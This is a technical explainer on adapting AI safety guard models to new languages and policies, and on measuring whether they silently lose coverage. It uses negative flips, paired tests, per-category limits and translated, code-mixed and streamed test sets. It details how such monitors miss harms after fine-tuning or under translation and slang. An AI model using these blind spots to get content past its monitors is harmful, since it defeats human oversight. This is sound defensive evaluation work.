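# Localizing a safety classifier without losing its original coverage

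## What a guard model is and what localizing it changes

A guard model is a classifier that labels the text going into or out of an AI system as safe or unsafe, and often names a harm category, such as fraud or self-harm. It has its own weights and runs beside the chatbot or other model it protects. Most guards were trained on English text and a general list of harms, so an organisation that serves speakers of another language or has its own rules often has to adapt, or localize, one before relying on it. Localizing a guard can reduce its original coverage, meaning the inputs, harm categories and languages it classified correctly before. For example, a guard trained to catch insults in Singapore's colloquial English may stop catching English requests for help with fraud, and a team that checks only its Singaporean test scores would not notice the loss.

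*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) defines two jobs for a guard. In prompt moderation, the guard classifies whether the user's request is unsafe, and in response moderation, it classifies whether the reply is unsafe given the request. The two results can differ, as in an example from *Llama Guard* by Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), where a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and an AI agent suggests stealing one from a zoo. The reply is criminal planning even though the question is harmless. A guard that checks prompts acts before the main model generates anything, so the operator can still block the request, route it elsewhere, log it or escalate it, as *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes.

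Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, set the pattern for many later guards. Inan and colleagues further trained Llama 2, a general language model with 7 billion parameters, on about three quarters of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. The guard's input contains a list of harm categories with descriptions, an instruction to judge either the user or the AI agent, the conversation, and the required output format. The first line of output is "safe" or "unsafe", and if it is "unsafe", a second line lists the codes of the violated categories. The probability that the model assigns to "unsafe" as the first word serves as a score, and the operator picks the threshold above which a text counts as unsafe.

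### Fixed categories and written policies

A guard's taxonomy is its list of harm categories. Llama Guard's has six: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, regulated substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. A guard with a fixed taxonomy learns its list during training and gives a text the same label wherever it runs. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) object in *Shieldstral* that content suited to a cybersecurity research tool could be deeply harmful on a mental health platform. According to Mistral AI's August 2026 announcement, *Introducing Shieldstral*, moving a fixed-taxonomy guard to a new setting means retraining it, because the categories are stored in its weights.

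A policy-conditioned guard receives the rules as part of its input. Shieldstral takes a piece of content and one yes/no question, for instance whether the content promotes violence. It computes a raw value z for each of the two possible answers and turns the pair into a score between 0 and 1:

s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

A score above 0.5 counts as a violation. To enforce a different rule, the operator writes a different question without changing the model's weights.

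The distinction between the two designs is less clear than this suggests. Llama Guard takes its categories from the input, and Inan and colleagues trained it to apply only the listed categories by deleting the violated ones from the list in some training examples and changing the label to "safe". But all of that training used one set of six categories. Two lists from 2026 also differ on which guards are adaptable. *TRACE* (2026) marks Nvidia's 8-billion-parameter Nemotron guard as accepting custom categories and Google's ShieldGemma as not accepting them, while Calvi and colleagues report the reverse.

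A guard model can also accept a policy without applying it. For *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) built a test of 543 conversations governed by custom rules, many about business conduct. When they gave Llama Guard 3 the rules as an extra category, it scored 13.1% on F1, a combined measure of missed harms and false alarms explained below. The conversations were deliberately hard, with long policies and users trying to trick the agent, so this is a low point rather than a typical score. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) found a milder version of the problem with images, where models often detected risky content but did not consistently change the verdict when the policy changed.

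The first version of Llama Guard is no longer current. Among the guards in use in 2026, Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard (Qwen, 2025), a multilingual guard for prompts and responses, work from fixed categories. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and Shieldstral take a policy as input. So does PolicyLM, a small model that Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026), in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*, describe as fast enough for live chat. Other guards combine the two designs. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) and *SingGuard* (2026) describe guards with a default taxonomy that operators can narrow, extend or override with new rules, and *SingGuard* gives regional constraints as a reason to do so. Some operators may skip dedicated guards altogether and use general models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which *BELLS-O* (2026) includes in its comparison of supervision systems.

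### A new language or a new policy

Localizing a guard to a new language keeps its rules but changes the text it has to classify. Singlish, the English creole of Singapore, is a good example because its speakers mix languages within a single sentence, which linguists call code-mixing. In *LionGuard*, a report on a classifier built for Singapore, Foo and Khoo (2024) explain the word "chionging", which joins a Chinese word for rushing to the English ending "-ing". They also explain "ceca", the abbreviation for a trade agreement between Singapore and India, which in Singlish is a slur for Indian nationals. A policy against hatred based on nationality already covers that slur, so the correct label is "unsafe", but a guard that knows only standard English is unlikely to catch it.

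A new policy changes the correct answers, even when the text stays the same. Hoover and colleagues cite Air Canada, which had to honour refunds that its chatbot had mistakenly offered to customers. A message promising a refund is harmless under Llama Guard's six categories but violates an airline's rule that the chatbot must not offer refunds. A new policy can also be looser. For example, a medical service may want to block sexual content but allow discussions of anatomy.

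Real projects often involve both changes at once. *BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a multilingual benchmark with rules extracted from 17 regulatory sources in 13 jurisdictions, and it treats French and Canadian French as separate settings. A guard moved from Paris to Montreal would work in a familiar language but under a different regulator.

How to judge whether the guard has lost anything depends on which change was made. If only the language changed, every old answer should still hold, but if the policy changed, some old answers should be different and the old test set is partly out of date.

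### Scarce local data, fine-tuning and LoRA

In *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a review of 50 studies, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) write that most methods for making language models safe assume large annotated datasets, which most of the world's languages lack. Translating English data is the cheap substitute. Zhao and colleagues argue that translation often loses the expressions and cultural meanings on which a safety judgment depends, and a translated English dataset seems unlikely to include "ceca" as a slur at all.

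Collecting more local text does not solve the problem either, because little of it is harmful. Foo and Khoo collected 8.9 million comments from Singaporean forums, where moderators had often removed the most toxic ones. Although they drew half of their 138,000 examples from discussions likely to contain unsafe text, only about 6% of the final set was labeled unsafe, and 82 texts concerned self-harm. English datasets can also have few examples in some categories. Llama Guard's had 89 self-harm prompts. A local dataset of a few thousand examples may therefore have almost none in some categories, too few to test reliably whether the guard still handles them.

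Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on new examples. For each example, it computes a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that loss. The old training examples aren't used unless someone adds them, so nothing in plain fine-tuning prevents the model's old answers from changing, although many may stay the same.

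LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a form of fine-tuning that trains far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning. It freezes each original weight matrix W and learns two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million parameters. With an inner dimension of 16, B and A together hold about 131,000, less than 1% as many. Calvi and colleagues trained Shieldstral both ways and saw no significant difference. LoRA reached an F1 of 87.1% against 87.8% for full fine-tuning on one validation set, and 84.4% against 83.9% on another. They started from a general language model with no guard behaviour to lose, so the comparison doesn't show which method better protects original coverage.

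The word "frozen" can mislead here, because BA can change the output for any input while it is attached, including English inputs that nobody meant to affect. Removing BA restores the original guard exactly, which is a practical advantage.

### Recall, precision, false positive rate and F1

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 texts, 200 of them unsafe, and a guard produces these invented counts:

| | Guard flags the text | Guard passes the text | Total |
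|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe text | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Safe text | 40 | 760 | 800 |

Recall is the share of unsafe texts that the guard flags, here 150 of 200, or 75%. The false positive rate is the share of safe texts that it flags, here 40 of 800, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are unsafe, here 150 of 190, or about 79%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here about 77%.

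F1 is a convenient single score, but it does not show whether a model's errors are mostly false alarms or missed violations. At one stage of Shieldstral's development, the model had an F1 of 61.1% on a set of unfamiliar categories. Its precision was 90.8% and its recall was 46.0%, so about nine in ten of its flags were right, but it missed more than half of the violations.

A guard can also score well by flagging nearly everything. Foo and Khoo tested Llama 2 as an automatic labeller on 200 difficult texts, 143 of them unsafe. It reached 100% recall and 73.0% precision, for an F1 of about 84%. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 53 of the 57 safe texts, a false positive rate above 90%. Precision was still fairly high because most of the test texts were unsafe. In live traffic, where unsafe texts are usually a small minority, most of the model's flags would be false alarms. Recall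 and the false positive rate are safer measures for a localized guard because neither depends in this way on the mix of safe and unsafe texts.

### Llama Guard's early adaptation tests

Inan and colleagues tested how well their guard, Llama Guard, could adapt to someone else's rules. They reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision and recall across all thresholds and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. On Meta's own test prompts, Llama Guard scored 0.945.

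Llama Guard's developers first adapted it by changing only its input, and tested it on 1,680 prompts that OpenAI had labelled under its own taxonomy. Llama Guard scored 0.837 with its original categories, 0.847 with OpenAI's categories in the input, and 0.872 when the input also included descriptions and two to four examples per category. OpenAI's moderation service scored 0.856 on the same data. The gains are modest, but the original guard was preserved, since its weights did not change and the old instructions could be restored at any time.

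In the other test, Inan and colleagues changed the weights. They fine-tuned Llama Guard on 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the training data of ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations between users and AI systems with toxicity labels. With 20% of the data, it roughly matched a plain Llama 2 model trained on all of it. This is good evidence that a guard is a better starting point for a new policy than a general model. But the comparison only gives scores on ToxicChat, so it doesn't show whether the fine-tuned guard could still reach 0.945 on Meta's prompts. Inan and colleagues invited other researchers to study the trade-offs between taxonomies.

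### Four reasons for a lower score on the old test

If a team runs the old test after localizing its guard and the score has dropped, the cause may be forgetting, meaning that training on the new data has damaged the guard's ability to tell certain harmful texts from harmless ones. But Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* that such drops often occur when a model still has the knowledge but no longer applies it to the old task. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) points out that a single accuracy reading cannot distinguish erased knowledge from hidden knowledge. The harm from what the guard lets through is the same in both cases, but the repair differs because brief training on a few old examples can bring hidden knowledge back.

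A shift in scores relative to the decision threshold can produce the same drop. If fine-tuning pushes all scores down, an unsafe text that used to score 0.6 may now score 0.4 and pass, even though the guard still ranks it above every safe text. In *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) reported a similar problem in image classifiers. They fine-tuned models on some of the classes the models had already learned, and in one case accuracy on the remaining classes fell from about 23% to about 3%. The models could still tell the remaining classes apart but scored the fine-tuned classes too high, and adding a constant to the other classes' scores recovered the lost accuracy.

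Guards may not fare as well. Mai and colleagues saw noticeable damage with Adam, a common training algorithm, when its settings were poorly chosen. Moving the threshold also works only if the scores vary. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict and found that 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one, which left almost no room to adjust the threshold.

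Fine-tuning may also have broken the guard's output format. The software that reads the guard's answers looks for a particular word in a particular place, but a fine-tuned guard may start to answer in another language or add an explanation. In an extreme case, Inan and colleagues tested plain Llama 2 on ToxicChat without any further training and set its score to zero because it produced only malformed outputs. In deployment, recall falls if the software treats unreadable answers as "safe", and the false positive rate rises if it treats them as "unsafe".

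Forgetting, a shifted threshold and a broken format are all losses, because the guard now gets examples wrong that it used to get right. An intended policy change is not a loss. If a licensed cannabis shop removes Llama Guard's category for regulated substances, questions about growing cannabis should go from "unsafe" to "safe", but the old test will count each one as a missed harm. The team has to relabel those examples under the new policy before it compares scores. A negative flip, an example that the old guard judged correctly and the new one judges wrongly, is evidence of loss only if the correct answer has stayed the same.

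## How to test for a silent loss

A silent loss is a drop in original coverage that the reported scores don't show. To rule one out, a team has to run the old guard and the localized guard on the same old examples, exclude the examples whose correct answer has changed, and compare the two guards in each harm category. A published experiment can't rule out a silent loss if it reports only the score on the new local test or a single average on the old one.

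### Negative flips and backward transfer

The most direct measure counts negative flips. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, defined the negative flip rate for image classifiers:

negative flip rate = (examples the old model gets right and the new model gets wrong) / (all examples)

A positive flip is an old mistake that the new model corrects. Accuracy changes only by the difference between the positive and negative flip rates, so it can stay the same while many individual verdicts change. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of the same image classifier that differed only in their random starting weights. Both reached 78.3% accuracy, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the images, which implies a negative flip rate of about 5.2%.

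Text classifiers have the same problem. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2021) reports that retraining the language model BERT with a new random seed turned about 2% to 11% of test examples into negative flips, depending on the task. Moving to a larger BERT raised accuracy on one task by 0.35 points, but the negative flip rate was 2.82%, about eight times the gain. So any retraining is likely to flip some verdicts, whether or not the new data does any damage. A team can run the same localization with several seeds and look for flips that recur, which are more likely to come from the local data.

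The negative flip rate can't exceed the new model's error rate, which makes it hard to compare a strong model with a weak one. Cai, Mansimov and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP*, therefore introduced the negative flip impact:

negative flip impact = negative flip rate / error rate of the new model

Negative flip impact is the share of the new model's errors that the old model would have avoided. Cai and colleagues give the example of a new model that corrects 6% of the test cases but gets wrong another 5% that the old model got right, for a net gain of one point of accuracy. If the new model's error rate is 10%, half of its errors are new, so its negative flip impact is 50%.

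An evaluation of a guard should report both measures separately for unsafe and safe texts, because a combined rate would count a missed suicide threat the same as a blocked recipe. A negative flip on an unsafe text is a newly missed harm, and on a safe text it is a new false alarm.

Continual learning researchers, who train one model on a sequence of tasks, often report backward transfer instead. It comes from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*. After each of T tasks they test the model on all of them, and write R(t, i) for the accuracy on task i after training on task t. Backward transfer averages the change on every task except the last:

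BWT = [(R(T, 1) − R(1, 1)) + ... + (R(T, T−1) − R(T−1, T−1))] / (T − 1)

A single localization involves two tasks, so the formula for backward transfer reduces to the score on the original test after localization minus the score before it. A negative value means forgetting. In one of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's experiments, a plain network learned 20 rotated versions of a handwritten-digit task. Its backward transfer was −0.08 after one pass over each task's data and −0.40 after five passes.

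Backward transfer offsets losses with gains, so Cai and colleagues' model would score +0.01 despite all its new errors. The term also refers to more than one formula. *FreeMOCA* (2026), a paper on malware classifiers, averages the change over every later training stage instead of measuring it only at the end. Suppose a guard's score on its first task goes from 90% to 80% and back up to 88%, while its score on the second task goes from 90% to 86%. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's formula gives −3 points and the *FreeMOCA* version gives about −5.3, so anyone reporting backward transfer has to specify which formula they used.

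### One category can collapse while the average rises

A hypothetical guard covers ten harm categories and is tested on 100 unsafe prompts in each. Before localization, its recall is 90% in every category. Afterwards, recall rises to 94% in nine categories but falls to 60% in the tenth, fraud. The localized guard catches 9 × 94 + 60 = 906 of the 1,000 prompts, so overall recall rises from 90% to 90.6%.

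| | All ten categories | Fraud only |
|---|---|---|
| Recall before and after | 90.0%, 90.6% | 90%, 60% |
| Backward transfer in recall | +0.6 points | −30 points |
| Negative flip rate, at least | 3% | 30% |
| Negative flip impact, at least | 32% | 75% |

The flip figures are minimums because recall alone doesn't show how many flips cancelled out. Even at the minimum, about a third of the remaining misses are new, so the overall negative flip impact gives a warning that the average recall does not. Only the right-hand column identifies the affected category.

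Guards perform unevenly across categories even before anyone localizes them. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested guards against the safety policies of particular platforms, and on Instagram's rules their average F1 was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. With gaps that wide, a guard's overall score depends heavily on which categories the test examples come from.

Both common ways of averaging F1 across categories can hide a loss in one category. Micro F1 pools all the verdicts before computing the score, so the common categories dominate it. Macro F1 computes a score for each category and takes the mean, which gives a rare category the same weight as a common one. But in a ten-category test, each category counts for only a tenth of the mean, so small gains in nine can outweigh a large loss in one. The lowest category score and the largest drop in any category are more useful,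 and they take no extra work to report.

### What a guard scores by flagging everything

F1 has a second weakness. If a guard flags every text, its recall is 100% and its precision equals p, the share of test examples that are unsafe. Its F1 is therefore

F1 = 2 × p × 1 / (p + 1) = 2p / (1 + p)

A guard that flags everything gets an F1 score of 33% when a fifth of the test set is unsafe, 67% when half is, and 89% when four fifths are. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) derives the formula for these scores as a special case of a more general one.

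By the same formula, flagging every text in Foo and Khoo's labelling test would have given an F1 of 83.4%, so Llama 2's score of about 84% was only about one point better.

Lipton and colleagues also prove that if a classifier has no information about a category, its expected F1 is highest when the threshold is set to flag everything. Suppose fine-tuning during localization has wiped out the guard's ability to recognize fraud. If the team then retunes the fraud threshold to maximize F1, the threshold will tend to fall until the guard flags nearly all texts as fraud, and fraud recall will look excellent.

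The remedy is to report the false positive rate and the share of unsafe examples beside every F1 score. A guard that flags everything always has a false positive rate of 100%, but its F1 score depends on the share of unsafe examples. It would score 67% on an old test that is half unsafe and 11% on local data that is 6% unsafe. Readers therefore need that share to compare F1 scores across the two tests. If one guard scores 80% on the old test and another scores 60% on the local data, the second may well be the better guard.

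### Paired tests and the number of examples

Some differences between two guards are due to chance. When both guards have judged the same texts, the data are paired, and *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) names McNemar's test as the standard way to compare them. The test counts only the texts that exactly one guard judged correctly, which consist of b negative flips and c positive flips. If the two guards are equally accurate, each flip is equally likely to go either way. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split between b and c at least as lopsided as the observed one.

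If flips in either direction are equally likely, the probability that all n are negative is (1/2)^n. A two-sided test doubles this, because n positive flips would have been just as surprising. Five flips give 2 × 1/32 = 0.0625 and six give 2 × 1/64 = 0.031, so it takes at least six flips, all in one direction, to reach the usual threshold of 0.05. A category with fewer than six test examples can never show a significant loss, even if the new guard misses all of them. Many people use a chi-square approximation for larger samples, but *Comparison of ontology alignment systems across single matching task* (2017) advises at least 25 disagreements for it, and the exact calculation is easy enough to use at any sample size.

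*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) argues for a one-sided version of the test when the only concern is whether a changed model has become worse. Under that version, five negative flips are enough. A one-sided test is reasonable for localization if the team chooses it before seeing the results.

Their experiments also show why a single flip proves little. When they reran an unchanged 8-billion-parameter Llama model, sometimes with different software or hardware, 1.3% to 2.8% of its answers flipped between right and wrong. Tiny rounding differences can change a model's output even when its settings rule out random sampling. Compressed versions of the model flipped more often. One flipped on 8.7% of the examples with no loss of accuracy, while another flipped on 9.0% and was significantly less accurate. The flip rates are nearly the same, so telling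 the harmful change from the harmless one requires comparing how many answers flipped in each direction.

Kübler and colleagues then compare ways to combine several tests. The pooled test adds up all the flips as if they came from one dataset, and works best when a loss is spread across tasks. It can miss a loss confined to one task. In the ten-category example, pooling could give 30 negative flips against 36 positive ones, for a one-sided p-value of about 0.81, even though fraud alone, with 30 negative flips and no positive ones, has a p-value of about one in a billion. The "max drop" test finds the task with the largest loss relative to its random variation, and simulates how large that figure would be by chance. It works best when a single task collapses. Since localization can plausibly damage one category and spare the rest, max drop seems the better default, with the pooled test run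 alongside it.

Testing every category separately raises the chance of a false alarm. If nothing has changed and a team runs ten independent tests at the 0.05 level, the chance that at least one is significant can be as high as 40%. The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.005. At that level, a two-sided test needs nine flips in one direction instead of six.

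How many examples does a category need? Suppose the old guard's recall is 90% and the team wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 80%. If the two guards have judged different texts, the standard formula for the number of texts per guard is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.1² ≈ 196

The value 1.96 corresponds to the 0.05 significance level and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. The bracket with 0.9 and 0.8 accounts for random variation in the two recall figures, and 0.1 is the difference to detect. So each guard needs about 200 unsafe examples in that category. Detecting a smaller fall, from 90% to 85%, takes about 680. Correcting for tests across ten categories raises the 200 needed for the larger fall to about 330. Even 200 is more than twice the number of self-harm prompts in Llama Guard's whole dataset.

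Pairing the two models' results on each text greatly reduces the number of texts needed. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives the paired formula, which replaces the bracket with the variance of the difference between the two models on each example. If 10% of the unsafe texts become negative flips and there are no positive flips, detecting the same drop takes about 70 texts, or nearly 80 with the exact test. If 15% are negative flips and 5% are positive flips, it takes about 150. Across 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that the unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many examples as the paired one.

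Several common sample-size calculators return the number of examples per group for an unpaired comparison. Kotawala shows that reducing this number to allow for the correlation between the two models can make the sample too small. With three of the five formulas and tools tested, the result was about half the examples needed, 515 instead of 1,028 in the worked case.

The paired test requires the original classifier's decision on each example. If a developer publishes only a recall figure, everyone else has to rerun the original classifier or use the unpaired test. The easiest precaution is to save those decisions, and preferably the scores behind them, before fine-tuning starts.

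### Six kinds of test text

A localized guard has to face several kinds of text, because each can expose a failure that the others miss.

| Test set | What it contains | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen original set | The old guard's test texts, unchanged | Lost harm categories and new false alarms |
| Parallel translation | The same texts in the local language | Verdicts that depend on the language |
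| Native local text | Texts by local speakers | Missed slang, local targets and local scams |
| Harmless lookalikes | Safe texts with alarming words | Over-blocking |
| Code-mixed text | Sentences that switch languages | Failures that neither language shows alone |
| Streamed text | Replies cut off at successive points | Late flags and premature alarms |

Of the six sets, only the frozen original set measures original coverage directly. Xie and colleagues suggest using either an existing development set or a collection of critical use cases, but testing a guard requires both, since a general set will contain few examples of the rarest harms. The team should not train on these texts or use them to choose a threshold, so any old examples mixed into the training data must come from elsewhere. The team should also freeze the input template, the threshold and the software that reads the guard's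 output, so that it can tell a forgotten category from a broken format.

Removing test questions whose results stay the same under random noise saves money, but it's a poor idea for localization. A guard that no longer detects a category may miss even its most obvious examples, and those are the texts a noise test would discard. The method is sensible for compression, where the changes are small and resemble noise. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times with some randomness on about 12,000 questions and found that 5,604 never flipped. Removing those questions kept roughly 86% of the flips that one kind of compression caused.

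A parallel translation keeps the meaning and the correct label fixed, so the two versions of each text form a pair. But translated text lacks local expressions, as Zhao and colleagues describe. Native text includes them but has no matching English version. If recall is 85% on native Singlish and 90% on English, the gap may reflect harder examples rather than a worse guard, and measuring it requires a larger sample because the texts are unpaired. The fairest way to use native text is to compare the old and new guards on the same texts.

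Harmless lookalikes are safe requests that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. They matter after fine-tuning because a guard can raise its recall by reacting to more words. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), untrained guards wrongly flagged 0% to 4% of XSTest, a public set of such lookalikes. One fine-tuned guard flagged about twice as many as a later version, which was trained with extra harmless examples and a penalty for changing the original guard's scores on harmless text. The later version still had a false positive rate of 4.8%. An ordinary set of safe texts might not have shown the difference, because most everyday messages contain no alarming words.

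The best test for code-mixed text uses the same request written in English, in the local language and in the mixture people use. If a guard flags the first two and passes the third, the mixing is the problem. Word-by-word substitution is an easy way to produce mixed sentences, but speakers habitually switch languages at certain points, so a local reader should reject any that sound unnatural.

When a chatbot streams a reply, it displays the text while still generating it, so the guard has to classify unfinished text. A guard that performs well on complete replies can still flag a harmful one only after the user has read the dangerous part. Repeated checks also give the guard more chances to raise a false alarm. With a 1% false positive rate per check and 20 independent checks, about 18% of safe replies would trigger at least one alarm. The real figure should be lower because successive checks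 on one reply are far from independent. A team can find it only by cutting test replies at many points and running the guard on each partial reply. The report should give the share of safe replies flagged at any point, and how much of each unsafe reply was displayed before the first flag.

### Agent guards under translation

The most careful recent use of parallel translation is *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026), which tests whether an agent guard's verdict depends on the language of the user's request. An agent guard checks each action that an AI agent proposes, such as sending an email, before the agent carries it out. Demirkiran and Ernstberger started with 1,220 labelled steps, 868 safe and 352 unsafe, from tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work. The steps came from only 58 different user instructions, which they translated into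 German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic. They left everything else identical, including the proposed action, so the correct label could not change.

The team checked that file names, amounts and dates were unchanged in the translations, and two AI models judged whether each version still described the same task. People read all the German, French and Turkish versions. Nobody on the team could read Swahili or Amharic, so for those they relied on the AI judges and on translating the text back. They repaired four Amharic instructions. They froze every file before running the guards on it.

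Their main refinement is a placebo. Besides the translations, each guard received the English instructions with trivial changes to the spacing, which should affect nothing. Subtracting the flips under this placebo removes the guard's own instability:

placebo-adjusted flip rate = flip rate under translation − flip rate under placebo

The subtraction is necessary because OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b changed 12.7% of its verdicts under the placebo alone. Without a control, those changes would look like a severe weakness in whatever was tested next. Six English rewordings provided a further check on whether any change of wording has the same effect as a change of language.

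Among nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, the average adjusted flip rate was 1.5 points for French, 2.1 for German, 3.1 for Turkish, 4.2 for Swahili and 4.4 for Amharic. The four guards built for agents were the least stable, averaging 6.3 points on Swahili and Amharic. English rewordings had a smaller effect than translation on every guard whose verdicts changed at all.

These rates count verdict changes in both directions, including corrections, so they measure instability rather than harm. The results for Amharic show how much that matters:

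| Guard | Placebo-adjusted flip rate, points | Change in false positive rate, points | Change in recall, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldAgent, 7B | 10.3 | −3.8 | +1.7 |
| Nemotron 3.5, 30B | 4.1 | +5.0 | +1.7 |
| TS-Guard, 7.6B | 4.1 | +1.8 | +0.3 |
| Nemotron Nano, 9B | 2.7 | −1.4 | −7.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Flip rate, the share of verdicts that change between languages, does not show which guard lost the most recall. ShieldAgent changed the most verdicts but became more accurate on balance, because it blocks 44% of the safe steps in English and fewer in Amharic. Nemotron Nano had a modest flip rate but the largest loss of recall in the study.

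The flips were also concentrated in particular requests. TS-Guard changed 9.3% of its verdicts on Turkish overall, but on one request for a hotel in Paris, the share of steps it blocked rose from 12% to 92%. Demirkiran and Ernstberger acknowledge that this clustering probably makes their error margins too narrow. A test set therefore needs many different requests, not just hundreds of steps from the same few.

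Removing the user's request from Gemini's input changed none of its 3,660 verdicts on the original steps. Gemini was classifying the action from the rest of the record and apparently did not use the request in any language. Its perfect stability makes it robust on this benchmark but is not evidence that it understands Amharic.

The study compares languages, and none of its guards were localized, so it can't show that fine-tuning causes or cures any of this. But almost the same design can test localization. A team can run the old and new guards on the frozen set, the translated set and a placebo version of each, and count only negative flips instead of all flips. The entire study produced 489,000 verdicts for about $1,460 in computing, so cost is a weak reason to skip the test.

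### Matching labels and listing intended changes

An old test set often uses different categories from the new policy, so the safest comparison starts with the verdict both guards share, safe or unsafe. To compare results by category, the team has to decide how each old category maps to the new ones. Llama Guard, for example, has a single category for violence and hate. If a local policy splits it into two, the team can merge the new labels and compare recall as before. The comparison is harder when the local policy merges old categories. If it puts weapons and drugs together under "illegal goods", the new guard's category labels no longer show which of the two it detected. The team should then group the results by the old labels of the test texts and check only whether the new guard classified each text as unsafe.

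Some categories will overlap only partly, and somebody has to relabel their examples under the new policy. An AI model can do much of this work, but it will make errors. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) used GPT-5-Nano to apply a written policy to two safety datasets, and it agreed with the human labels on about 92% and 93% of the examples. That is good, but the remaining 7% or 8% is larger than many of the losses a team would want to detect. Random labelling errors mostly add noise to a paired comparison, since both guards are scored against the same wrong labels. Systematic errors are worse, because if the judge and the new guard both miss a certain kind of fraud, for example, the judge will mark the guard's misses as correct. People should therefore check at least the examples on which the two guards disagree.

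The team has to list the intended changes before training begins. For each old category, the team records whether the new policy keeps, narrows, widens or drops it, and marks the examples in the frozen test set whose correct answer changes. It then counts negative flips only on the unmarked examples. On the marked ones, it counts how many verdicts changed as planned. Without a list written beforehand, the team could too easily dismiss a drop in recall on drug-related texts by deciding that the new policy was meant to be looser on drugs.

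New clauses need a separate score as well. Sandoval and Topcu added a clause that treats an assistant's agreement to help with a harmful request as a violation, even if the reply contains nothing harmful. They reported recall on that clause separately from recall on the clauses the guards already covered. A combined figure could have risen because of the new clause while recall on the old ones fell.

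### Setting a limit for each category

The team should also set a release limit, the most loss it will accept, before seeing the results. Sandoval and Topcu used one in a simulation where new kinds of harm kept arriving in the traffic of Llama Guard 3. They accepted an update only if recall fell by no more than 5 points and the share of safe items blocked rose by no more than 5. Most updates changed a small add-on that corrects the guard's verdicts, but in one case they fine-tuned the guard itself on 480 examples, with five random seeds. Recall rose by 6.3 points on average, which would have looked like a success if they had measured only recall, but in four of the five runs the guard exceeded the limit on blocking safe items.

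Their experience also shows that a small test is unreliable. The gate used 300 held-out labels, and the recall figures had a standard error of 3 to 7 points, as large as the limit itself. After they refitted the add-on to the fine-tuned guard, all five versions passed on a large test set, but one failed by a single unsafe item on a fresh set of 300 labels. These were overall figures, and splitting 300 labels evenly across ten categories would leave 30 for each, safe and unsafe together.

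The guard should therefore pass only if the data rule out a loss larger than the limit. A measured loss below the limit is not enough, and neither is a McNemar test that finds no significant difference, because a test on few examples rarely finds one. Suppose a category has 100 unsafe examples, with 4 negative flips and 2 positive ones. Recall has fallen by 2 points, but the one-sided 95% upper bound on the loss is about 6 points, so the guard fails a 5-point limit. With 400 examples and the same flip rates, the upper bound is about 4 points and the guard passes. Even zero negative flips among 50 examples is compatible with a true rate of almost 6%.

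This rule will sometimes block a good guard because the team has too few examples, but it also shows the team where to label more examples next. The limits can differ between harms. A team might reasonably accept a 5-point loss on profanity but only a 1-point loss on self-harm, although verifying a 1-point limit takes at least several hundred examples. A team may be unable to collect that many for the rarest harms, and an honest team would then report that the test could not establish whether coverage survived.

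### Running both guards after release

No test set covers everything users write, so the old guard should keep running for a while on a copy of live traffic. Its verdicts needn't affect users. The team logs every message on which the two guards disagree and has people label a random sample of those messages. Messages on which the guards agree can't contain a flip, so they don't need labels for this test.

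Suppose the guards disagree on 4,000 of a million messages. Reviewers label 300 of those and find that the old guard was right in 200. That suggests about 2,700 negative flips per million messages and about 1,300 positive ones. Separating the messages that only the old guard flagged from those that only the new guard flagged shows whether the problem is missed harm or over-blocking. One large limitation is that this method can't detect harms that both guards miss. The only way to find those is to review a small random sample of the messages that both guards passed, which will reveal common failures much sooner than rare ones.

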